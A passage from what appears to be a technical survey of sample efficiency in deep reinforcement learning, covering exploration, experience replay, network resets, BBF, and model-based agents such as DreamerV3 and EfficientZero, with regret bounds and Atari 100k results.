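All of these methods help an agent learn from rewards it has already received, so they don't help if it never receives any. For example, suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two buttons. An agent that presses buttons at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰). Until its first success, every return is zero. If a Q-learner's values also start at zero, its prediction errors are all zero, and the basic policy gradient multiplies every update by the zero return, so neither kind of agent learns anything from these failures.

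An agent could open the lock in far fewer attempts if it could see its progress. Suppose a light shows the current position and a wrong choice resets the lock. An agent that remembers which buttons it has tried at each position fails at most once per position, so it opens the lock by the 21st attempt. Rewarding each correct choice would also make the problem quick to solve, because even an agent that explores at random could then learn one position at a time. But if the lock gives no sign until the 20th choice, every method has to try combinations one after another, and even an agent that never repeats one needs about half a million attempts on average. The difficulty depends on both what the environment reveals and how the agent explores.

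An agent learning StarCraft may play worse at first when it tries a better strategy. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. Air units could be stronger, but the agent would have to build them and learn to control them over thousands of steps. If it builds a few and uses them badly, it loses more often, and training pushes it back to ground units. The agent is also very unlikely to find a complete air strategy by chance, because it has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

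### Human games as a guide

To get around this problem, DeepMind used human games throughout AlphaStar's training. The ratings of 149 and 1,540 given in the first section are the two ends of a longer comparison, in which Vinyals and colleagues limited training to ten billion steps:

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitated policy | 1,020 |
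| The same, with a penalty for straying from that policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data rated below StarCraft's built-in "very easy" opponent, which had a rating of 418. Assuming its steps were as long as the full AlphaStar's, it had played for more than a century.

Starting from the imitated policy explains only part of the improvement. Reinforcement learning from that starting point added only 84 points to imitation alone. Penalizing the agent for departing from human play during training added another 380, and giving it human strategies to follow added 140 more. These additions probably helped because an agent trained without them soon drops most of the strategies it copied, before it has learned to use them well. The penalty and the human strategies make it keep trying them.

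In the same set of tests, allowing AlphaStar to act faster lowered its rating, from 1,540 at the normal speed limit to 1,392 without a limit. Vinyals and colleagues suggested that the faster agents may have spent their training perfecting the control of individual units instead of learning new strategies.

The rating of 149 can't be attributed to poor exploration alone. An agent that starts from random parameters also has to learn what the units are and how to control them. The only reward in this test was the result of the game, so ten billion steps may have been too few.

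### Self-play as a curriculum

OpenAI Five learned without human games, and self-play helped make exploration manageable. An agent that starts out playing only professionals loses every game, and its value function soon predicts this perfectly. Every return then equals its baseline, so the agent has nothing to learn from. In self-play, both sides start out equally bad, so even a small improvement wins more games. The opponent improves along with the agent, which OpenAI called a natural curriculum. After several days of training, OpenAI Five's heroes consistently used basic human strategies.

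In AlphaStar's test without human data, the agents also played against current and past versions of themselves, but self-play alone wasn't enough. OpenAI Five also had shaped rewards, which gave it feedback on the first gold it collected and the first building it damaged, much like a reward for each correct button on the lock. Agents that received only a win/loss reward lacked this feedback, so their slow learning could come from noisier updates, poorer exploration, or both.

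OpenAI Five also trained for much longer than the AlphaStar agents in that test. Rerun alone used about 1.7 trillion steps, 170 times the AlphaStar agents' limit. The two games differ too much to say which of these advantages mattered most.

The developers also encouraged exploration directly by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. In early training, the standard bonus worked best. With a smaller one, the agent explored too little, and with a larger one, its play became too random. Removing the bonus slowed learning but didn't stop it.

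The developers also randomised the heroes' starting level, gold and other properties, so that the agent sometimes began in situations it would rarely have reached by itself. For part of each training game, they assigned heroes at random to different areas of the map and penalised them for leaving, but a later test showed little benefit from this.

Exploration could fail even late in training. When Berner and colleagues gave the agent control of a new action, it sometimes quickly learned never to use that action. It had tried the action in the wrong circumstances, so it never discovered the rare ones in which the action helped. The scripts that chose items and abilities spared the agent some of these problems by supplying reasonable choices that it would otherwise have had to find.

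### Exploration without the exponential cost

Random play takes a million attempts to open the lock because each extra choice doubles the number of combinations. A model-free agent can explore systematically instead, while still learning its values directly from experience.

*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin et al., 2018) studies a version of Q-learning that favors actions the agent has rarely tried. It adds a bonus to each action's estimated value to form an upper confidence bound (UCB), an optimistic estimate of how good the action might be. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often in a given state. Because Q-learning passes values back from each state to the one before, the agent also learns to head for distant states where it has untried actions. It stores a table of values and visit counts, but no model of which states its actions lead to.

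Jin and colleagues measured the algorithm's regret, the total reward that it loses during learning compared with following the best policy from the start. They proved that, leaving out logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than:

√(H³ S A T)

Here H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. None of them appears as an exponent. Because the bound grows only with the square root of T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the agent keeps learning.

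For the lock with lights, doubling the number of choices from 20 to 40 raises the number of attempts random play needs from about a million to about a trillion. Under the slightly weaker guarantee for the simplest version of the UCB algorithm, the number of attempts grows roughly with the sixth power of the lock's length, so doubling the length multiplies the attempts by about 64.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP*, proved a similar result for tasks that go on indefinitely with discounted rewards. They also cite an earlier model-free method, delayed Q-learning, that avoided exponential growth in this setting. The exponential growth therefore comes from exploring at random, and a model-free agent can avoid it.

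These proofs describe the worst case, and their bounds can be enormous, so they don't show that model-free learning is efficient in practice. For the 20-choice lock, the guarantee allows hundreds of millions of attempts, many more than random play needs. Dong and colleagues' bound includes the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁷, which is 10¹⁴ when the discount factor γ is 0.99. *Is Q-Learning Provably Efficient?* (2020), an extended analysis with the same title as the 2018 paper, points out that a second term, √(H⁹S³A³) ignoring logarithmic factors, dominates the bound when the agent has had little experience. The guarantee is therefore weakest early in learning, when sample efficiency matters most.

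The proofs also allow for model-based learning to have an advantage. The best possible regret for any method grows as √(H²SAT), and model-based methods achieve it. The guarantee for Q-learning is worse by a factor of √H. Since regret grows with the square root of T, Q-learning could need up to H times as many steps to reach the same average loss, or 20 times as many for a 20-step lock. If the formula applied to a game of 20,000 steps, the factor would be 20,000. However, this compares two guarantees, so it doesn't prove that every model-free method needs that much more experience.

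### Exploration in recent deep agents

Visit counts help little when the agent almost never sees the same screen twice. Researchers have trained additional networks to estimate how new a situation is, but these add complexity and computation. According to *Counteractive RL* (Korkmaz, 2026), many leading agents still use the ε-greedy rule.

Korkmaz tested replacing the random exploratory action with the one the agent currently rates lowest. Early in training the ratings are close to random, so the lowest-rated action is on average about as good as any other. But its low rating makes the prediction error larger, which makes the update larger too. Korkmaz argues that the agent therefore learns more from each exploratory step.

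On Atari 100k, the new rule raised the median score of a model-free DDQN agent from 0.038 to 0.093, where 1 is the human reference. The new score is about 2.5 times the old one, an improvement of roughly 150% rather than the 248% Korkmaz reports, and it is still below a tenth of the human level. The rule makes better use of a small budget, but it doesn't direct the agent to unexplored parts of a game as the UCB bonus does. A larger prediction error may also mean only that the initial rating was too low, without revealing anything useful about the game.

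Agents that learn a model have exploration problems too. Suppose the agent at the fork from the first section has a model that wrongly predicts the room on the right is empty. It always goes left, finds the reward it expected, and never collects the evidence that would correct its model. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the closed-loop identification problem. Some methods, including SOMBRL (2025), address it by measuring how uncertain the model is. Mete and colleagues instead train the model to be slightly optimistic by nudging its predictions towards outcomes with higher rewards.

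With this change, the mean Atari 100k score of DreamerV3, a model-based agent that trains its policy on sequences generated by its learned model, rose from 0.97 to 1.53. However, two of the 26 games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 97% of the gain. In Krull, the average score doubled while the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few unusually good results must have produced the increase. Neither game is known for rare rewards.

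The results on games with rare rewards were mixed. In Private Eye, the average score nearly doubled, from 894 to 1,676, but the median stayed at 100 and the human reference is 69,571. In Montezuma's Revenge, a common test of exploration, the optimistic agent reached the same score as the original with less experience. In Freeway, where the player scores a point by guiding a chicken across a busy road, both versions of DreamerV3 scored zero, the same as random play. The optimistic version of STORM, another model-based agent, averaged 6.4 points there, against a human reference of 30.

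## Why experience is hard to reuse

An agent learns little from one game, so one remedy is to train on the same game many times. How well this works depends on the learning method. OpenAI Five failed to learn competent play when it used each piece of experience in about six updates. BBF, a Q-learning agent from 2023, used each step in roughly 250 updates and reached a human-level average score on Atari 100k.

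### Data from an outdated policy

The basic policy gradient averages over the actions that the current policy would choose. Suppose an older policy picked a certain action 50% of the time and the current one picks it 60% of the time. The stored data then contain too few examples of that action. The agent can correct for this by multiplying each update by a probability ratio:

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

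The ratio is 1.2 for this action and 0.8 for the alternative. The correction works well for a single decision because the weights average 1 and are all close to 1.

For a sequence of decisions, the agent multiplies the ratios together to get the sequence's weight, because each choice also affects which situations come later. After 100 such decisions, a typical weight is 0.13, but the average is 1 because a few sequences have very large weights. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of stored sequences by the average squared weight to estimate how many new sequences would be equally useful. Here the average squared weight is 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, so 50 stored sequences are about as useful as one new one.

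Much smaller changes have the same effect in a long game. If the probability of each of the 20,000 decisions in a Dota game shifts from 50% to 51%, the average squared weight is about 3,000. An agent that corrected whole games in this way would learn about as much from 3,000 old games as from one new game. This is why on-policy methods discard their data after at most a few updates.

AlphaStar learned from stored games, so it needed some correction. Vinyals and colleagues capped the ratio at 1, which rules out enormous weights but slightly biases the result. A product of capped ratios can never grow. In the 60% example the capped ratio averages 0.9, so after 20 decisions the average product is 0.12 and later events hardly count. The problem is worse in StarCraft because the ratio treats many actions as different choices even though they have nearly the same effect, such as sending a unit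 to either of two neighbouring points. To reduce the problem, Vinyals and colleagues applied the correction separately to the action's type, its timing and its other details.

These difficulties help explain why AlphaStar's win rate in the test described earlier rose from 49% to 73% when the agents switched to TD(λ), which updates the value function without correcting for old data. Treating slightly old data as new did less harm to the value function than correcting it. AlphaStar used each piece of experience only twice, so this may not hold for much older data.

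### OpenAI Five's tests of old and repeated data

Berner and colleagues measured how much old data slowed OpenAI Five's learning. Their system published new parameters for the agent every 32 updates, so they could measure the data's age by how many versions behind it was. Early in the project, the machines running the games played a whole game before sending any data. By then the data was several hours and thousands of updates old, and the updates computed from it were often useless or harmful.

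The developers tested smaller delays by holding data back in a queue. A delay of about eight versions slowed training markedly, even though it was only a few minutes in a project that lasted months. They therefore aimed for a delay of at most one version in the final system. A run that used only fresh data learned about as much per update as the normal system, but took nearly three times as long to reach the same skill because machines had to wait for each other.

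The developers also varied sample reuse, the average number of times each piece of data is used in an update. Using data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. When they tried to raise reuse to eight, they reached about 6.3, and that agent's rating levelled off below 75, while a simple hand-written program rated about 105. A run that produced almost twice as much data as it used did slightly better per update than one that used each piece once on average, probably because random sampling in the latter case picks some data twice and some not at all.

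Learning speed in these tests means progress per update, which is different from sample efficiency. An agent that uses its data twice collects half as much new experience per update, so if it needs twice as many updates, it needs the same total experience as before. If it uses its data three times and still needs twice as many updates, it needs about a third less experience. Moderate reuse therefore seems to have wasted computation without saving much experience, and heavy reuse prevented the agent from learning to play well.

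The tests covered only about the first week of training and used an eighth of Rerun's batch size. The developers raised reuse by running fewer games at once, so the agent also saw less variety, which may explain some of the slowdown.

### Replay in Q-learning

Q-learning avoids the product of ratios. Its update uses only a state, an action, the reward and the next state, which remain a valid record of the environment whichever policy chose the action. The agent can therefore store its past steps in a replay buffer and train on random batches of them.

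The replay ratio is the number of updates per environment step. DQN made one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. With batches of 32 stored steps, it used each step about eight times. BBF's replay ratio is 8, so with the same batch size it uses each step about 256 times. Raising DQN's ratio to 8 doesn't work, for several reasons.

One reason experience is hard to reuse is that the agent overestimates its values. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is wrong by +1 or −1 at random. The higher estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so on average it is 0.5 too high. With 18 actions, the most an Atari agent has, it is almost always +1. Q-learning uses this maximum in its target, which passes the error back to earlier states. Normally the agent tries the overrated action and corrects the estimate. The more updates it makes between new steps in the environment,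 the further the error can spread before that happens.

A standard remedy, double Q-learning, uses one estimate to choose the action and another to value it. In the example, the second estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, so the error averages out.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of overestimation. When an action earns a reward, the agent raises its value on the current screen. The next screen looks almost the same, so the network raises the action's value there too. That makes the same action likely to be the maximum in the next target, which raises its value again. In the worst case, a single reward of 1 inflates the estimate to 1 / (1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. In the Atari game Alien, the researchers found that the best-rated next action matched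 the previous one far more often than chance would predict. This fits their explanation, but repeating an action is often correct in Atari games, so some of the matches may be too.

### Why the estimates can grow without limit

Overestimation can turn into complete instability when an agent learns from its own estimates (bootstrapping), uses a neural network that shares parameters between states, and trains on data that doesn't match what its current policy would produce. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) reports this happening in practice, but a textbook-style example with one parameter shows how it works.

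Suppose the network values one state at w and the next state at 2w. All rewards are zero, so w should be 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an update on the first state gives:

w ← w + 0.1 × (0.99 × 2w − w) = 1.098 w

The update has made the error bigger. Both values depend on w, so raising the first state's value towards the second's also raised the second's. The episode ends after the second state, so an update there has a target of 0 and multiplies w by 0.6. If the agent replays both steps equally often, as it would meet them in play, w shrinks to zero, but if it replays the first step at least six times as often as the second, w grows without limit.

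Removing any one of the three ingredients solves the problem. A table would store a separate value for each state. An agent that used actual returns would have a target of 0 in both states. An agent that learned on-policy would visit both states equally often.

Nikishin and colleagues saw similar runaway estimates in DrQ, an agent that learns to control simulated bodies from images. In one run of a task where a figure had to stand up, the estimates rose far too high and stayed there for hundreds of thousands of steps. In another task, where the agent had to balance a pole and rewards were very rare, it made no progress even though about 2% of its stored attempts had reached the goal. Better exploration wouldn't have helped, because the agent had already found the reward.

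### Overfitting to early experience

Replay also gives old experience more weight than new. If the agent samples evenly from all its stored data, then by step 100,000 it has used the data from step 1,000 almost seven times as often as the data from step 50,000. Nikishin and colleagues found that an agent can fit its early data so closely that it learns poorly from later data, a problem they called the primacy bias.

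"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" showed that overfitting to early experience can impair later learning. One experiment used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method, to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. After the first 100 steps, the agent made 100,000 updates on those steps alone and then continued training as normal. Almost a million steps later, it still hadn't recovered.

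The problem also appeared in a more realistic setting, with nine updates per step. The agent performed badly at that ratio because its network had lost the ability to learn from its stored experience. The experience itself was good enough, since a new agent with random parameters learned quickly from it and approached the best possible performance.

Researchers call this ability plasticity. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which many of a network's units became inactive during training, or its internal representations became less varied. They measured the ratio of the largest parameter in each layer to the layer's 99th percentile. This ratio grew during training, and it grew more when experience was reused more heavily, at replay ratios of 2 and 4 rather than 1. A few parameters had come to dominate their layers, which may make the network slower to adapt. The measurements don't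 establish that this imbalance causes the loss of plasticity.

### Resetting the network

Nikishin and colleagues addressed this by resetting some or all of the network's parameters to random values at regular intervals while keeping all the stored experience. They reset only the last of five layers in SPR, an Atari agent, every 20,000 steps, and all of SAC's parameters every 200,000 steps. Performance dropped after each reset, but the agents could immediately train on all their stored experience and usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Performance was much worse when the stored experience was deleted too.

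On Atari 100k, resets raised SPR's score from 0.38 to 0.48, where 1 is the human reference. These scores are interquartile means (IQM), which average the middle half of all runs, leaving out extremely high or low results. On simulated control tasks, resets raised SAC's score from 501 to 656 and DrQ's from 569 to 762, out of 1,000.

The benefit of resets depended on how much the agent reused its data. At four updates per step, resets improved SPR by over 40%. At 32 updates per step, where SAC with resets did best, they more than doubled SAC's score. Resets didn't help on some tasks, such as a running cheetah task that SAC already learned reliably. Standard ways to prevent overfitting, such as penalising large parameters, didn't solve the problem by themselves.

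A reset takes almost no computation, but performance temporarily collapses afterward, which could be a serious drawback outside a simulation. A robot that suddenly behaves at random could damage itself before it recovers.

### How BBF reached human-level scores

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, combined resets with a larger network to create BBF. They started from SR-SPR, a version of SPR with resets that could already use replay ratios of up to 16, and changed it as follows:

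- **Network.** BBF has a 15-layer network, with each layer four times its usual width, where most earlier agents used three convolutional layers.
- **Replay ratio.** The agent makes eight updates per step, or about 800,000 in its two hours of play.
- **Resets.** Every 40,000 updates, or about five and a half minutes of play, the agent replaces its final layers with random ones. It also moves its convolutional layers halfway towards random values, where SR-SPR moved them 20% of the way.
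- **Length of the return.** After each reset, the agent's targets add up ten steps of actual rewards before relying on an estimate. Over the next 10,000 updates, this number falls to three.
- **Discount factor.** Over the same period, γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997, so the agent looks about 33 steps ahead at first and about 333 steps ahead later.
- **Weight decay.** Each update shrinks the parameters slightly, which reduces overfitting.

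BBF changes the return length to balance speed and accuracy. An agent learns faster from targets that include many actual rewards, but its value estimates end up less accurate, partly because an older policy chose the actions that led to those rewards. BBF uses these targets when its network has just lost most of what it had learned, and targets with fewer rewards later.

BBF's components depend on each other. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged SR-SPR's network without the other changes, its performance collapsed. BBF's performance improved as its network was widened to four times the standard width, then levelled off. A target network is a slowly changing copy of the main network that supplies the estimates used in updates. It had made only a small difference to SR-SPR but was essential for BBF. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* ranks the larger network as BBF's most important component,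 followed by the replay ratio and the resets.

BBF also kept a training task from SPR in which the network predicts its own internal representation of future screens. Removing this task substantially reduced performance. BBF counts as model-free because it never uses these predictions to plan or to generate training data, but EfficientZero, a model-based agent, has a very similar training task. BBF's success is therefore not evidence that an agent can do this well without learning to predict what will happen next.

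### What the scores mean

BBF's interquartile mean score on Atari 100k is 1.045, which matches the human reference by this measure. BBF is also far more sample-efficient than the DDQN that people overtook within minutes in Tsividis and colleagues' study. Like DDQN, BBF has no explicit model, so the lack of one can't explain most of the gap between DDQN and people.

However, BBF beats the human reference in only 12 of the 26 games. Its mean score of 2.247 is much higher than its median of 0.917 because it does extremely well in a few of them. It also scores lower on the full set of 55 Atari games. Schwarzer and colleagues tested whether they had tuned it too closely to the benchmark by removing its components one at a time on the 29 other games. The components generally helped even more there. On those games, BBF about matched a DQN with 500 times as much training data. (Elsewhere the paper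 compares BBF's two hours with 256 hours for DQN, a factor of 128.)

In exchange, BBF needs a lot of computation for each hour of play. Training on one game, with less than two hours of play, takes about ten hours on half of an A100, a data-centre GPU, or about five GPU-hours. (The paper also gives about six hours on a single GPU.) EfficientZero took 8.5 hours with four GPUs and about 512 processor cores, and IRIS, another model-based agent, took a week on half an A100. BBF therefore needs relatively little computation for an agent of this kind, but its training still takes several times longer than the play it learns from.

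### Results in 2026

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) is one of two papers from 2026 that report modest improvements on BBF. Feigenbaum and colleagues trained five BBF networks together and averaged their value estimates, which makes the estimates less noisy. To save computation, they used a replay ratio of 2 throughout. At this ratio, BBF scored an IQM of 0.84 and the five-network version scored 0.96. A single BBF network about as large as the five combined scored only 0.72, so the extra parameters helped only when they were divided among separate networks.

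The five networks needed about eight times as much computation as one. Raising BBF's replay ratio from 2 to 8 should need only about four times as much, since it means four times as many updates. Schwarzer and colleagues' BBF also scored higher at a ratio of 8 than the five networks did at 2. These results come from different sets of runs, but they suggest that increasing replay improves BBF with less computation than using five networks, at least up to a ratio of 8.

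Chen and colleagues combined several networks with rules to counter the overestimation they had described. They reset a layer only when a few of its parameters had become too dominant. Their agent reached an interquartile mean (IQM) of 1.070 and beat the human reference in 14 games.

| Model-free agent | Year | IQM | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER (an earlier Atari agent with settings adjusted for little data) | 2019 | 0.183 | 0.191 |
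| SPR | 2021 | 0.380 | 0.433 |
| SPR with resets | 2022 | 0.478 | 0.512 |
| BBF, 8 updates per step | 2023 | 1.045 | 0.917 |
| Five BBF networks, 2 updates per step | 2026 | 0.96 | not given |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | 2026 | 1.070 | 1.045 |

Chen and colleagues' IQM is only 0.025 above BBF's, and they give no margin of error for it. Their mean score is lower, at 1.799 against 2.247. On this evidence, the large improvement came between 2019 and 2023, and the newer agents score more evenly across games but are not clearly better overall.

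### Rankings with little and much data

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that many papers on learning from little data drew wrong conclusions because they compared new agents with the wrong baselines. They used the agents that did best at 200 million frames, assuming these would also do best at 100,000 steps.

The argument rests partly on a known result for simpler, linear value functions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the lowest regret that an algorithm can guarantee after K episodes grows as:

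d √K + I √d K

Here d is the number of features that the value function uses, and I measures how badly it fits even with the best parameters. Adding features usually improves the fit, so I usually falls as d rises. For a small value function with d = 25 and I = 0.1, the formula gives 25√K + 0.5K. For a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.01, it gives 100√K + 0.1K. The small one has less regret for about the first 35,000 episodes, and the large one has less after that.

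Korkmaz found a similar pattern in Atari. A dueling network, a design from 2016, estimates the value of the state and the advantage of each action separately. With 100,000 steps, it had a median score of 0.230. Three later algorithms that learn the whole distribution of possible returns, the stronger approach when data is plentiful, had medians between 0.053 and 0.094. However, one of the three, C51, had a slightly higher mean than the dueling network (0.311 against 0.292).

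How much credit a new method deserves depends partly on the baseline it is compared with. The original DrQ paper reported an 82% improvement over DER. DrQ is built on a dueling network, and Korkmaz found that it improved on the plain dueling network by only 11%. In a later reproduction by other researchers, DrQ did worse than the dueling network. Korkmaz also points out that the 26 games in Atari 100k were chosen partly because existing agents could make progress on them.

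Korkmaz didn't test BBF, whose large network helped even with little data, as long as resets and weight decay kept it from overfitting. Small networks therefore aren't always better when data is limited. But BBF's results do support the broader warning about rankings. When Schwarzer and colleagues extended training to a million steps at a replay ratio of 2, SR-SPR lost its lead over SPR, while BBF stayed ahead of both. A million steps is still only a fiftieth of the usual Atari budget, so the test doesn't show how BBF would rank against agents designed for 200 million frames.

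## What a learned model of the environment saves

A plain Q-learner learns nothing from a failed attempt at the 20-choice lock described earlier, but in the version with lights, the attempt reveals which buttons are right, and a model of the environment keeps this information. Agents with learned models have some of the highest scores after two hours of Atari play, although the best model-free agents come close. A wrong model can mislead an agent that relies on it.

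### What a transition teaches besides its reward

The lock with lights has 20 positions and two buttons, so 40 facts describe it completely, and an agent can learn nearly all of them before it first opens the lock. A planner can then compute the value of every position at once after finding the reward. A one-step Q-learner that uses each experience only once needs 20 successful attempts before any value reaches the first position.

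In a video game, an agent can learn more from each step by predicting the next screen than by relying on the reward alone. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the agent's internal description of the next screen contains at least a few hundred numbers, while the reward is a single number and often zero. Learning to predict that description therefore gives the agent hundreds of corrections per step instead of one. Some of these corrections are useless, since the agent also learns to predict scenery that has no effect on the game.

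An agent can practise and plan with the resulting model, and can also use it to work out what its current policy would have achieved from a situation it met long ago. An agent with a model may still need a lot of experience. AlphaZero had the exact rules of its board games and still played 21 million games, which Ye and colleagues estimate would take a professional 11,500 years at five games a day.

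### Practising inside the model: DreamerV3

DreamerV3 uses its model, a neural network known as a world model, to generate practice. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe a cycle with these steps:

1. The agent plays the real game and stores what it observed, did and received.
2. An encoder compresses each stored image into a set of discrete codes, and a recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier codes and actions. From these, the world model learns to predict the next codes, the reward and whether the episode continues. It also learns to redraw the image, which forces the codes to retain what was on the screen.
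3. Starting from stored moments, the policy picks an action, the world model predicts the result, the policy picks again, and so on for 16 steps. The model predicts only codes and rewards here, so it doesn't need to draw any images.
4. The value function learns from the returns in these imagined sequences and, with less weight, from the stored ones.
5. The policy learns by REINFORCE, with the value estimate as a baseline and a bonus for entropy.
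6. The agent goes back to the real game and acts from its policy, without looking ahead.

The policy therefore learns from imagined data, using the model-free rule from the first section. The current policy chooses every imagined action, which avoids the problem of outdated data. The agent can also generate as many imagined sequences as its computing power allows.

The model doesn't replace the value function. In DreamerV3, imagined sequences last 16 steps and the discount factor is 0.997, so if rewards arrive at a steady rate, those steps make up only about 5% of the return. The other 95% comes from the value estimate at the end of the sequence.

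*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes world models as a way to use real interaction only to train the model, while all the trial and error happens inside it. In DreamerV3, training the model and trial and error are harder to separate, because the improving policy determines which parts of the game the model is trained on next.

### Searching inside the model: EfficientZero

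EfficientZero, the agent built by Ye and colleagues, plans before every action. One network turns the screen into an internal state, a second predicts the next state and reward for a given action, and two more supply a policy and a value estimate.

The search repeatedly follows a path of imagined actions from the current state. At each step it gives priority to actions with a high estimated value, a high probability under the policy, or few previous tries. When it reaches a new state, the value network estimates that state's value, and the search uses the result to update its estimates along the path. After a fixed number of repetitions, the agent counts how often the search chose each first action. These counts usually make a better policy than the policy network's output, so the agent uses them to choose its action and trains the policy network to match them.

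EfficientZero is based on MuZero, which searches in the same way. With only two hours of play per game, MuZero had a median score of 0.227, well below the 0.415 that the same comparison gives SPR, a model-free agent. Ye and colleagues concluded that MuZero's model had too little to learn from, since its only training signals were rewards, values and policies. They made three changes:

- **Predicting the next state.** The agent compares the state it predicted with its encoding of the screen that actually followed.
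- **Predicting sums of rewards.** If a Pong player stands still while the ball flies past, it is hard to say at which step they will lose the point but easy to say that they soon will. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward over several steps.
- **Updating old experience.** For older data, the agent counts fewer of the stored rewards and runs a new search with its current policy from the point where it stops counting. In the game Up N Down, this reduced the average error of the value targets from 0.657 to 0.569.

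The full agent had a mean score of 1.943 and a median of 1.090. (The paper's running text gives 1.904 and 1.160, but its scores for individual games match the first pair.) Without next-state prediction, the mean fell to 0.881 and the median to 0.340. Removing either of the other changes reduced the mean to between 1.4 and 1.5.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to robot control, where an action can be any combination of forces and no search can try them all. Its search samples a limited set of actions and concentrates on the most promising. When learning from old data, the agent now averages the value estimates from the whole search. Early in training, and for recent data, it still uses the stored rewards because the model may be less accurate.

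### Sample bounds for small problems

The regret bounds for Q-learning given earlier reflect both the difficulty of exploring and the difficulty of estimating values. To separate the two, theorists assume a simulator that supplies a random next state for any state and action, so the learner never has to explore to reach a state. They ask how many samples the learner needs to estimate all values to within ε. The results below are for tabular problems with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1.

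In *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013) analysed the simplest model-based method, which counts how often each action led to each state, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, and plans with them. They also proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) found that plain Q-learning needs more samples than this method. In *Variance-Reduced Q-Learning Is Minimax Optimal*, Wainwright (2019) showed that a modified version of Q-learning matches the model-based method.

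| Method | Samples needed, without constants and logarithms | Per state and action, for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based planning (Azar and colleagues) | SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) | 1 million |
| Plain Q-learning (Li and colleagues) | SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) | 100 million |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning (Wainwright) | SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) | 1 million |

With a discount factor of 0.99, values can be as high as 100, so an ε of 1 is 1% of the range. The formulas omit constants, so the absolute sample counts mean little, but their ratio shows how the gap depends on the discount factor. Plain Q-learning needs 1 / (1 − γ) times as many samples, or 10 times as many at a γ of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 333 at DreamerV3's 0.997.

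Li and colleagues trace the extra factor to the overestimation described in the previous section. If each state has only one action, there is no maximum to take and the factor disappears.

At the start of each round of Wainwright's method, the learner freezes its current values and uses a large batch of samples to estimate accurately what one update would do to them. During the round, it uses new samples only to estimate how the update for its changing values differs from the update for the frozen ones. Because the two sets of values are similar, most of the noise cancels out. The method is model-free because the learner stores values but no transition probabilities. Plain Q-learning's inefficiency in this setting is therefore not shared by all model-free methods.

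### When the environment has more structure

A model has little advantage over Q values when both are stored in tables that treat every state as unrelated to the others. Suppose instead that a state consists of 20 on/off switches, and that each switch's next setting depends only on its current setting and on which of two actions the agent takes. There are about a million states, so a table of Q values needs about two million entries. A model that uses this structure needs only 80 entries, four for each switch. Even with a model this simple, the value of a state may depend on all 20 switches together.

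Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Model-Based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that, in problems made of such loosely connected parts, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with episode length for any model-free learner but only polynomially for a model-based one. They assume that the model-based learner is told in advance what kind of structure to look for. They also define a model-free learner as one whose only information about a state is the values its candidate value functions assign to it. BBF arguably falls outside this definition because of its extra prediction task.

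Tu and Recht (2019), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied a standard engineering problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control signal, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. If the state has 20 variables, each step provides 20 measurements of how the system moves but only one cost. They found cases in which a model-free method needs more samples than a model-based method to estimate how good a given policy is, by at least a factor of the number of state variables. They also found a family of problems in which policy gradients need more samples to find a good policy, by several such factors, even with the usual baselines. These results hold for linear systems in the limit of large amounts of data.

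In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues applied the same idea to games with a program called EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent). It assumes that a game consists of kinds of objects, rules for what happens when two kinds touch, and conditions for winning and losing. While playing, it infers which rules best explain what has happened, seeks out contacts between objects whose effects it hasn't yet learned, and plans by simulating the game under its current rules. In tests on 90 Atari-style games, it learned within minutes, about as fast as people, and also coped with new levels.

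EMPA is the strongest evidence that a model can bring learning close to human speed. But it receives a list of objects instead of an image, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize them. Its test games are also written in a description language built from the same kinds of rules that EMPA considers, which makes the true rules easy for it to find. They may be harder to find in the original Atari games.

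### Scores on Atari 100k

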